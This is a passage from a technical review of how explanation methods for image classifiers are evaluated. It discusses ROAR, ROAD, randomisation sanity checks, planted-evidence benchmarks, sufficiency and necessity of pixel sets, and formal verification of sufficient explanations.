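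This test is more informative than the insertion value, because training kept the top pixels and never hid them. The hidden pixels also form a contrastive set, so they should include at least one feature that caused the original label or was part of a cause. A smaller set narrows down where that feature could be. But the test replaced pixels with zeros, which was one of the replacements used in training. Zeros may also disrupt the classifier as well as remove evidence.

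Training the classifier to do well on these measures makes the results even harder to interpret. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) includes insertion and deletion in the classifier's training objective. Better scores may then mean that the classifier has become easier to explain, or only that it has learned to respond to masked pictures in ways that improve the scores.

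A mask can score perfectly on the quantity it was optimised for and still provide no information about the original prediction. Wagner and colleagues' "limousine" mask has the best possible sufficiency value for that label, although the network did not predict "limousine" for the original photograph of a lizard.

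## What happens when the model is retrained, randomised or given known evidence?

Faithfulness scores come from changing the input while keeping the network fixed. Researchers have also changed the network or its training data and checked whether the explanations change as they should.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to separate the effect of missing information from the disruption that replacement pixels cause, so they let networks get used to the replacement. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

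1. Train a classifier and compute a heatmap for every photograph in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the 10% of pixels that rank highest in each photograph with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30, 50, 70 and 90% replaced.
3. Train five new classifiers from scratch on each version, and average their accuracy on test photographs altered in the same way.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing random pixels. A good heatmap should do more damage than chance.

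ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.7% of complete ImageNet photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but classifiers retrained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the altered pictures were unfamiliar to the original network, rather than because information was missing.

The table gives the accuracy of the retrained classifiers on ImageNet. The last column comes from a variant that keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest.

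| How the pixels were ranked | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.1% | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detector | 71.6% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradients | 71.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.2% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 41.6% | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 39.2% | 10.4% | 53.4% |

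Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Removing the pixels it selected did less damage than removing pixels at random, as with the other two basic methods. Removing those selected by SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far more damage. Both methods compute 15 gradient maps from noisy copies of the photograph. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

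As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained classifier is not the one we wanted to explain, but we can still learn something about the original from a large drop in accuracy. If no classifier could do better than 40% without certain pixels, a classifier that gets 77% right must use something in those pixels in many of the photographs. ROAR doesn't quite establish that no classifier could do better, because it involves retraining only one architecture in one way. The conclusion also applies to the dataset as a whole, so we can't infer from it what the classifier used in any particular photograph.

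### When the evidence has a copy

We learn much less when accuracy doesn't drop. Suppose a classifier recognises cats only by their faces, and a heatmap correctly highlights the face. If we hide the face in every photograph and retrain, the new classifier can learn to recognise cats by their ears and tails. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the correct heatmap a bad score. If we had hidden the face from the original classifier instead, its accuracy would have fallen and the heatmap would have scored well.

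Hooker and colleagues recognise that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the evidence is gone, so they test removing several percentages of the features and look for a sudden drop. They demonstrated this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. When they removed the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, the retrained model's accuracy held up until all 12 useless features were gone. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the useless features look important.

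This is a good argument for retraining when the concern is unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't solve the problem of copies, because the sudden drop comes early only if the explanation ranks all the copies highly, and a faithful explanation of a network that uses only one copy would not do so.

Hooker and colleagues also warn against using ROAR on models that ignore some of their redundant inputs, such as a rule that checks for "A or D". They consider ROAR safe to use on neural networks because every input can contribute to the output. But an input that can contribute may not do so in a given case, as with the ears and tail in Network 2 of the cat example.

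### Compact holes do more damage

The methods rank in almost the opposite order in the table's last column. Removing VarGrad's top pixels lowered accuracy the most, yet keeping them also gave the lowest accuracy, ten points below keeping random pixels. Removing guided backpropagation's top pixels lowered accuracy the least at 90%, and keeping them gave the highest accuracy. Hooker and colleagues conclude that keeping pixels is an easier task, which separates the methods poorly.

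The shape of the selected regions may explain both results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the photograph. A network can infer much of a photograph from scattered pixels, so removing some does little harm and keeping only a few still leaves useful information, whereas removing one connected region takes out everything inside it.

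Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested how the shape of the removed region affects accuracy on bird photographs. Classifiers were 71.0% accurate when retrained on images missing a random half of their pixels, but only 28.2% accurate when the missing pixels formed a random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice of pixels contains any information about a network.

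They then blurred existing heatmaps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets.

A small example from the same paper shows how this can happen. An input has two features, each 0 or 1 at random, and the correct label always equals feature 1. A faithful explanation identifies whichever feature the network relies on, while a useless one identifies feature 1 whatever the network does. Removing feature 1 always destroys the information about the label, so the useless explanation gets the better ROAR score. An explanation can therefore score well on ROAR by identifying what predicts the label in the data, even if the network used something else.

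This bias should favour smooth perturbation masks. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 that included the extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues. These did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA, and much better than integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. With those two gradient methods, accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were removed. The researchers suspected that smoothness explained the small lead over InputIBA, and when they smoothed the InputIBA maps, the two methods performed about equally. Smoothness may also explain part of the much larger gap to the gradient methods, but the experiment didn't test that.

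### What the shape of the mask gives away

A retrained classifier can also learn from which pixels were removed. Jethani and colleagues warned that ROAR can pick up encoded predictions in this way. Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured the effect in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) by training a classifier on black-and-white masks alone, with no content from the CIFAR-10 images. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the complete images.

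They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the altered image, and let I(x′; C) be the mutual information between x′ and C, which measures how much one tells us about the other. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. On the right, I(x′; C | M) is the information the visible content gives about the label once we know the mask, and this is the part that should count. I(M; C) is the information about the label in the mask's shape alone. I(M; C | x′) is what the shape would add for someone who already has the altered image. If the hidden pixels are plain grey, anyone can see where they are in the altered image, so this last term is zero and all the information in the shape counts toward the score.

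The leak can make a good explanation look bad. Suppose a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap leads us to hide the object, but the retrained classifier can infer the side from the position of the hidden area.

Rong and colleagues made the hidden pixels harder to spot by setting each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four adjacent neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, the method solves their equations together.

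The new replacement made the test more consistent. When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour and the model was retrained, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new replacement, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also no longer changed the rankings much. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first.

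Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD (RemOve And Debias). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes.

This saves time and tests the network we want to explain instead of a retrained one. A feature can no longer look unimportant because a new network has learned to use its copy. It can still look unimportant if the original network already has a backup for it, a weakness ROAD shares with any deletion test. Smooth maps also keep their advantage, since Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

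It is also unclear how well ROAD suits perturbation masks, because Rong and colleagues tested it only on eight gradient-based methods. ROAD fills in removed pixels by averaging their neighbours. This works well for isolated pixels, but it would turn a large hole into a featureless patch whose outline a network could probably still recognise.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked for something more basic, that an explanation should change when we destroy what the network has learned. They proposed two tests:

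- **Parameter randomisation:** replace the trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compare the new heatmaps with the original.
- **Label randomisation:** shuffle the labels of the training images and train a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even after every layer had been randomised. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the rank correlation with the original map, treating positive and negative values as different, soon fell to about zero.

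A map that fails the randomisation test looks the same for a trained and a random network, so it cannot show what training taught the network to use. Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the parameters somehow. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an excellent score. A common measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, and independent noise maps have none, so they always score as very different.

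Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure, because randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the network can't respond to it before or after randomisation, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank both times. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around the randomised layers. In a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 categories after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated with the original scores.

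The result also depends on the choice of images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that many test images show a single object in the centre, which even a random network may respond to most strongly. The maps for the trained and random networks would then look alike, and both would be correct. Yona and Greenfeld built a task in which each image combines two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depends only on the one from a certain group of categories. On this task, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

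So guided backpropagation does respond to training in some tasks, which is a good reason not to reject a method everywhere just because it failed on one kind of image. Its maps of ordinary photographs still can't be used to tell whether the network was trained. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) makes a related point about integrated gradients. The outline of the image remains because the method multiplies its result by the input, so the method isn't necessarily acting as an edge detector.

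There is less evidence on optimised masks. Fong and colleagues randomised VGG16 layer by layer and searched for new masks with a version of their method that combines the preservation and deletion games. The masks changed considerably, but Fong and colleagues show this in pictures and don't measure the similarity. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained a separate network to generate masks and report that it passed both the ROAR and parameter randomisation tests.

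These results are unsurprising because the search for a mask depends on the network's scores, which change when the parameters are randomised. Masks can also differ between two searches on the same network, as Bansal and colleagues found. A convincing test would show that randomising the parameters changes the masks more than a new random seed does.

Even then, a mask could pass without showing the evidence the network uses. Randomising the parameters changes the network's outputs as well as its internals, so it can't reveal that the three cat networks all get the same mask.

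Phang and colleagues produced masks that located objects better by training the mask-drawing network against a changing pool of classifiers instead of one fixed classifier. This training favours regions that any classifier might use, and Phang and colleagues warn that the resulting masks may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

### Planting the evidence

We could score explanations directly if we knew what a network used. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tried to approximate this knowledge by building the training data themselves. They pasted objects from ten categories, such as dogs and backpacks, at random positions in scenes from ten categories, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations of object and scene category has 1,000 images.

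They then trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, and checked what each could do without:

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%. The object classifier clearly needs the object, and the scene classifier does at least as well without it. Since both can process the same image, an explanation method should highlight the object much more for one than for the other. Yang and Kim measure this with the model contrast score:

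MCS = G(object classifier) − G(scene classifier),

where G is the average value of the heatmap over the object's pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, across correctly classified images. Taking the difference prevents a method from doing well by leaving every map blank.

Yang and Kim compared gradient-based heatmaps and one concept-based method, but no optimised masks. They found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features, and that the methods' ranking depended on the measure.

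The contrast score would need adjusting for minimal masks. Suppose the object classifier's mask shows only the dog's face, which covers a tenth of the dog's area, and the scene classifier's mask shows none of the dog. Both masks could be correct, but the contrast score would be only 0.1. Measuring the share of each mask that lies on the object would be fairer.

Another of Yang and Kim's measures has a deeper problem. It uses a dog-shaped pattern optimised so that adding it to a scene hardly changes the classifier's scores. They reason that the pattern has no function, so a good heatmap should not highlight it.

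But a feature can take part in a computation without changing its result. In the third cat network, detecting the ears and tail together switches off the contribution of the face. If a photograph already shows the face and tail, adding the ears does not change the score, but the score now comes from the ears and tail instead of the face. Yang and Kim's measure would penalise a heatmap for correctly highlighting the ears.

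### Does the network use only what was planted?

If the planted feature is the only thing in the images that predicts the label, a network that does much better than guessing must use it. If other features also help predict the label, the network may use those too, even when the planted feature predicts it perfectly.

Yang and Kim's data include such a case. They trained ten more scene classifiers, adding a dog to every image of one kind of scene for the first classifier, two kinds for the second, and so on. In the first classifier's training images, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests. That classifier recognised 97% of the bamboo forests with the dog and still 78% without it. For the classifier trained with dogs in all ten kinds of scene, the figures were 95% and 93%.

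The dog made a difference to the first classifier, but in most images the forest alone was enough. These figures don't show whether the classifier used the forest when the dog was also visible. A benchmark that treats the dog as the correct answer would count a preservation mask as wrong for showing bamboo, even though the bamboo may be sufficient and the classifier may have used it. A mask that shows only the dog would get a perfect score, even if the dog and the forest both contributed.

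Removing every other clue to the label still doesn't quite guarantee that we know the correct map. Yona and Greenfeld say they know the correct maps for their paired photographs because a network can only be accurate if it attends to the relevant object and ignores the other. An accurate network must use the espresso, but it could also recognise that the baboon belongs to the irrelevant group and use this to select which half of the image to classify. The baboon would then be a control-flow feature, and a map that showed only the espresso would be incomplete.

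Features that researchers intend to be irrelevant can also affect the score. When Yang and Kim removed the object from images that the scene classifier had classified correctly, its confidence rose in 86.7% of them. Either the object had counted as evidence against the scene, or it had covered useful parts of the scene. In the first case, a heatmap that highlights the object may show a real influence.

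Newer work on masks has mostly used other tests. Trędowicz and colleagues, for example, evaluated SEAMS using insertion and deletion, comparisons between random seeds and a set of medical images. None of these tests gives the network known evidence to rely on. Good results on them show that the masks are small, stable and sufficient, but not how often the masks would reveal a planted shortcut.

Masks have uncovered shortcuts that nobody planted. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to recognise COVID-19. An optimised-mask method called iGOS++ sometimes highlighted printed characters on the X-ray, while Grad-CAM's coarser maps highlighted only the chest area. This discovery is useful, but one example doesn't show how reliable the method is. To measure that, researchers could train a network on X-rays in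 which only infected patients' images carry a printed character. They could then move the character to other patients' X-rays to confirm that it changes the diagnosis, and count how often the masks reveal it.

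## Does requiring both sufficiency and necessity help?

iGOS++, the method that highlighted the printed characters, searches for a mask that passes two tests at once. The network should still give the output when only the marked region is visible, and should stop giving it when only that region is hidden. A preservation mask can miss evidence and a deletion mask may cover only part of it, so a mask that does both jobs might come closer to what the network used.

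### One mask for both games

Dabkowski and Gal (2017) proposed this combination in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, around the time Fong and Vedaldi introduced their first masks. They distinguished the smallest region sufficient for the classification from the smallest region whose removal destroys it, and compared the two in a photograph of seals. The sufficient region showed little more than part of one seal's face and whiskers, yet the classifier was over 90% confident. The region that had to be removed was much larger, because it had to cover every sign of a seal.

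Their method looks for one mask m that minimises

λ₁TV(m) + λ₂A(m) − log f(Φ(x₀; m)) + λ₃ f(Φ(x₀; 1 − m))^λ₄.

TV(m) measures how rough the mask is, and A(m) is the average mask value, so the first two terms favour smooth and small masks. The third term is large when the score inside the mask is low. The last term is the score that remains when the mask is reversed, raised to the power 0.3. With this power, the term is still about a quarter as large at a remaining score of 1% as at 100%, so the search has to remove almost all of the score to make the term small.

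Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network on 250,000 photographs to draw the masks, so they did not have to run this search for each photograph. Once trained, the network could process more than a hundred photographs per second. To stop it from adapting to one replacement, they filled the hidden parts with blur half the time and with a random colour plus noise the other half. As with Ra-NEM, the speed comes from predicting the mask without testing it on the classifier.

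Results from I-GOS, the predecessor of iGOS++, show why a deletion term alone is not enough. In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019), removing the smoothness penalty made insertion values much worse but hardly changed deletion values. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*, I-GOS tended to break important features without covering all of them, especially with finer masks. iGOS++ therefore also rewards a high score inside the mask. Insertion values rose from 66% to 73% with masks of 7 by 7 cells, and from 59% to 72% with finer ones. Because the new term rewards this quantity, the increase mainly confirms that the search works. iGOS++ is still a standard comparison, and Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS against it in 2026.

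### Complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler call a set of pixels a complete explanation if keeping only those pixels preserves the label, hiding only those pixels changes it, and no smaller part of the set does both. The classifier's confidence when it sees only those pixels must also be at least δ·c, where c is its confidence on the original photograph. In the main experiments δ was 1, so confidence had to be at least as high as on the whole photograph.

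Their algorithm takes ReX's ranking of the pixels by responsibility and works on two pictures at once. One starts blank and the other as the full photograph. At each step, it reveals the next pixel in the first picture and hides it in the second. It stops when the network gives the first picture the original label with enough confidence and gives the second a different label.

The program never removes a pixel once it has added it, so the result depends on the ranking. For the cat classifier that needs either the face (B) or both the ears and the tail (A and C), the order B, A, C gives {A, B}, which is complete. The order A, C, B gives all three patches, because the face is still visible in the second picture after two steps. This larger set passes both tests but isn't minimal.

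The label of the leftover picture can be informative. When the program hid the complete set in a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet-50 labelled the rest "guenon", another monkey. Kelly and Chockler infer that the network relies on the muzzle to tell the two apart. This is reasonable because hiding the muzzle changed the label, provided that the zeros in its place did not themselves produce the new label. Other results are harder to interpret. In a photograph that MobileNet had wrongly labelled "ox", the label of the leftover picture was "moped".

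### How much of the photograph restores the confidence?

Kelly and Chockler tested three networks on three collections of photographs. They also replaced ReX's ranking with rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM. After finding a complete set, they added pixels, which they call adjustment pixels, until the confidence matched the original to four decimal places.

| Ranking | Enough for the label | Enough for the exact confidence |
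|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% of the photograph | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet-50, 61% on Swin | 59% |

A sufficient set can preserve the label even when the network's confidence is very low. For one photograph of a washbasin, ResNet-50's confidence was 0.6 on the whole photograph and 0.04 on the sufficient set, which was still the highest score among 1,000 categories. The complete set scored 0.757, more than the whole photograph, so the program had to add adjustment pixels to lower the confidence. When it stopped, 82% of the photograph was visible. Strangely, ResNet-50 also labelled the adjustment pixels "washbasin" when given them alone.

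The areas in the last column may depend more on the requirement that four decimals match than on which pixels matter. The three rankings differ greatly in how quickly they restore the label, yet they need almost the same area to restore the exact confidence. An exact match is also an odd target, since the washbasin needed extra pixels only because its complete set had produced a confidence above the original. The column is therefore weak evidence that networks use more than half of each photograph. A random ranking would have been a useful comparison.

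### When more evidence changes the answer

Non-monotonic classifiers are still a problem for complete explanations, because revealing a few more pixels can change the label of a sufficient set, as in the ladybug photograph. Kelly and Chockler define a stricter kind of sufficient set, which must preserve the label no matter which other pixels are visible. Their algorithm only approximates this, because it tests one growing set of pixels rather than every possible addition.

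When a classifier is not monotonic, a sufficient set and a contrastive set may not overlap, as with "even" and "choose" in the film review from Watson and colleagues. The sufficient set shows how the network responds to an almost empty review, and the contrastive set shows how it responds to a small change in the real one. Merging them would hide this difference.

Contrastive explanations are not generally equivalent to sufficient sets, although Kelly and Chockler state that they are. In the cat photograph, for example, the minimal sufficient sets differ from the minimal contrastive sets. Kelly and Chockler's proof starts from a completely hidden photograph and treats sufficient sets as causes, whereas contrastive explanations concern changes to the original photograph. If the two were equivalent, complete explanations would add nothing.

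Complete sets seem to contain useful extra information. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes a program that edits a scan until a classifier changes its label from "healthy" to "diseased". The program finds a similar scan that the classifier labels diseased, takes the pixel values from that scan's explanation, and shifts the values in a small region of the healthy scan towards them. When the edits had to stay small, values from complete explanations worked better than those from sufficient ones, and changed the label of 85% of brain scans at one threshold. But the program ignores how the pixels were originally arranged, so its success is weak evidence of which pixels the classifier used in the diseased scan.

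### Between sufficiency and necessity

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, treat the two demands as ends of a scale. Let f_S be the average score when the features in S keep their values and random values replace the rest. Let f_R be the average score when only the remaining features keep their values, and f_∅ the average when none do. For a given size limit, they look for the set S that minimises

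α·|f(x) − f_S| + (1 − α)·|f_R − f_∅|.

The first difference is 0 if S preserves the score. The second is 0 if the remaining features leave the score at its baseline. Setting α to 1 tests only sufficiency, and setting it to 0 tests only necessity.

In the cat example, with hidden patches counted as absent, {B} is sufficient, but its total is 1 − α because A and C keep the score at 1 without it. {A, B} and {B, C} both have a total of 0. When α = ½, a low total also guarantees that S has a high Shapley value in a game with two players, S and everything else. {A, B} gets all the credit in this game, and {B} gets half.

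No choice of α is neutral. When Bharti and colleagues predicted people's incomes from ten features, the best set of features changed as they moved α from 0 to 1. How it changed depended on whether they allowed three, six or nine features in the set.

Their experiment with brain scans is the strongest argument for testing necessity. In scans that a network had classified as showing bleeding, the sufficient masks covered one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, while the necessary masks covered at least part of every area. None of the ordinary heatmap methods they tried found necessary sets. A doctor who saw only a sufficient mask could wrongly conclude that the network had missed the other areas.

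However, "necessary" has an unusual meaning here. Hiding all the bleeding in one scan lowered the score to about 0.64, the network's score for an average scan. If the network answers "bleeding" for any score above 0.5, its answer would not have changed, so the set would be necessary by this definition without being a contrastive set.

In another experiment, the network classified whether a celebrity was smiling. The sufficient mask showed only the mouth. When the mouth was hidden instead, a generative model filled it in with another smile, and the network's classification stayed the same. The necessary mask also included the dimples and eyes. When all of these were hidden, about half the generated faces had no smile.

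Bharti and colleagues take this as a more complete picture of what matters to the network. But a network that looks only at mouths would give the same result. Hiding the mouth wouldn't change its answer, because the generator would infer a smile from the eyes and redraw it. So the eyes may be in the mask because the generator used them, even if the network did not. Bharti and colleagues recognise that their explanations depend on the choice of replacement, and here that dependence could mislead people about the network.

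### Two scores for each word

Combining sufficiency and necessity into one requirement also hides which of the two a feature satisfies. In a study of networks that detect hate speech, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022, *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*) scored each word separately for necessity and sufficiency. In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women isn't hateful.

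The method estimates necessity by replacing random groups of words that include "women" and counting how often the label changes. It estimates sufficiency by replacing groups that exclude "women" and counting how often the label stays "hateful". Replacements of small groups get more weight in the necessity estimate, and replacements that leave few original words get more weight in the sufficiency estimate.

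A language model supplies the replacements. Balkır and colleagues trained it only on harmless text, because an ordinary model might generate hateful text when given the name of a minority. The label would then stay "hateful" because of the new words, and the name would wrongly look sufficient.

They trained six classifiers, using three datasets and labels for either hate speech or general abuse. They calculated the scores from openly hateful test sentences about women and Muslims. They then checked how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups, such as "I love women."

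| Classifier | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Dataset 1, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Dataset 2, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Dataset 2, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Dataset 3, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Dataset 3, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

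Sufficiency predicted these mistakes well. Necessity was informative about a different mistake, flagging abuse that wasn't aimed at a protected group. The classifier with the lowest necessity scores flagged 37% of insults aimed at objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. The others flagged at most 14%, and the one with the highest necessity scores flagged none.

A single importance score can miss these differences. SHAP gave "Muslims" almost the same average importance in two of the classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, although one flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the other 22%.

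This is better evidence than most faithfulness scores provide, because Balkır and colleagues used the explanations to predict behaviour on sentences not involved in calculating them. But it covers only six classifiers and two groups. It also concerns the classifiers' general behaviour, so a high sufficiency score for "Muslims" doesn't show what produced the label of a particular hateful sentence.

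### Can we prove that a set is sufficient?

Everything so far depends on the replacements that researchers happened to try. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three kinds of sufficiency:

- **Fixed replacement:** the label stays the same when one chosen replacement, such as black, fills the hidden part.
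- **Probabilistic:** the label stays the same with at least a chosen probability when random values fill the hidden part.
- **Robust:** the label stays the same for every possible change to the hidden features, usually up to a maximum distance ε from their original values.

The same set of pixels can pass one test of sufficiency and fail another. Bassan and colleagues tested masks from Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method on handwritten digits. The predicted label stayed the same in 97.6% of cases when an attack changed the hidden pixels by up to 0.12, in 94.1% when random values replaced them, and in only 16.7% when they became black.

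Robust sufficiency can be easy to satisfy, even though it sounds like the strictest of the three because it covers every change. If ε is small, the "hidden" pixels remain almost fully visible. If ε = 0, nothing can change, so even an empty set is sufficient.

Bassan and colleagues also trained networks to output a small sufficient set along with each prediction. In one version, the sets for handwritten digits averaged 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and preserved the label in 99.1% of cases when random values replaced the other pixels. The network learned to choose the pixels and classify the masked digit at the same time, so its choice of pixels probably encodes the label, as it did with L2X.

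Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even with a fixed replacement. We can quickly check a proposed set, but we know of no method that quickly finds the smallest one in every case. With robust sufficiency, the problem is in a class that researchers believe is harder still, because even checking one set is difficult.

Confirming that a set is minimal is also hard. Kelly and Chockler prove that this is co-NP-complete for sufficient, contrastive and complete sets with a single replacement. Finding one smaller set that works disproves minimality, but there may be no short proof that no such set exists. Their algorithm, like the gradient searches before it, therefore only approximates a minimal set.

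### How large a network can we verify?

A verifier can prove robust sufficiency by calculating the lowest and highest values each neuron could take. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network that has three inputs and two categories. The original scores are 15 and 46, so the network chooses the second category. If the last two inputs stay fixed and the first can take any value from 0 to 1, the first category's score lies between 15 and 22 and the second's between 46 and 55. The second category always scores higher, so the two fixed inputs guarantee the label.

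The usual method, used by Gomes and colleagues, tries to drop features one at a time, which takes a separate proof attempt for each feature. To save time, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network with wider ranges. If the ranges still don't overlap, the proof also holds for the original network. If they do overlap, the program looks for a real counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

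In the toy network, the third input is enough by itself, but the proof fails on the merged network because its ranges, 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, overlap. Splitting off one neuron narrows them to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, so the proof succeeds.

This approach took about two minutes per image for handwritten digits, 20 minutes for CIFAR-10 and almost three hours for traffic signs. The images were at most 32 by 32 pixels, and the largest network had about four million weights, compared with more than a billion in EVA Giant. The hidden pixels could change by no more than 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10. Even so, the sets the program had reached by its time limit covered 23 to 30% of the image on average.

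These sets guarantee that no tiny change elsewhere can flip the label, which helps rule out certain attacks. They are not sufficient in the sense that a preservation mask is, because the network still receives almost the whole image.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also checked sets from SIS and from Anchors, a method that tests random replacements. At most 25% of them counted as sufficient on any dataset, and none of the SIS sets for CIFAR-10 did. By contrast, Bassan, Eliav and Gur had found that 98% of SIS sets for digits withstood changes of up to 0.12. They used a different network and tested the sets with attacks, which can miss counterexamples. A verifier that uses approximate ranges can make the opposite mistake and fail to confirm a sufficient set.

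*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by discarding irrelevant features without going through them in a particular order. It produces smaller sets in less time than an earlier verifier on medium-sized to large networks. The sets may not be minimal, so *FAME* also estimates how far from minimal a set could be in the worst case.

The other approach is to use networks that are easier to analyse. In a neural additive model, a small separate network processes each feature, and the model adds up the results. Suppose the total is 6 points above the cut-off, and changing three features could lower it by up to 5, 2 and 2 points respectively. To keep the total above the cut-off, we can fix either the first feature or both of the others. Both sets of fixed features are minimal, but the first is smaller, and we can find it by fixing the features with the largest possible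 effect first.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this idea to find the smallest sufficient set with far fewer proofs. After sorting the features, they need a number of proofs that grows only logarithmically with the number of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that finding the smallest provable set remains intractable for neural networks in general, so most methods look for a set from which nothing can be removed.

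In an additive model, we can also read each feature's contribution to the total directly. So the strongest guarantees apply to the models where we least need a mask to find the evidence used. In ordinary networks, even a perfect proof that a set of features is sufficient would not show whether the network uses them, as with {B} in the third cat network.

### Back to the three patches

Requiring both properties helps with some classifiers. If a network answers "cat" only when it detects both A and C, the smallest deletion mask marks just one of them. The only complete set is {A, C}, which contains both causes. A complete set is also a contrastive set, so it always contains at least one feature that is a cause or part of one, though this is guaranteed only relative to the replacement.

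The classifier that needs B or both A and C is more difficult. {B} fails the deletion test and {A, C} does too, so the complete sets are {A, B} and {B, C}. They are the same size, and nothing in the definition favours either. All three cat networks have these same two complete sets, because they give the same outputs. By Halpern's definition, though, different patches caused the answer in each network:

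| Network | Patches that were causes or parts of causes | {A, B} | {B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | leaves out C | leaves out A |
| 2 | B | adds A | adds C |
| 3 | A and C | adds B, leaves out C | adds B, leaves out A |

Neither set matches the evidence that any of the networks used. Listing both sets would at least show that there are two, but comparing them could mislead. In Network 3, B is the only patch that the answer did not depend on, yet it looks like the safest choice because it is the only patch in both sets.

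## Does masking the network's internal parts get closer to what it uses?

The three cat networks give the same outputs and differ only in their internal computation, so masking the photograph cannot distinguish them. Researchers can instead leave the photograph unchanged and mask parts of the network.

### Masking channels instead of pixels

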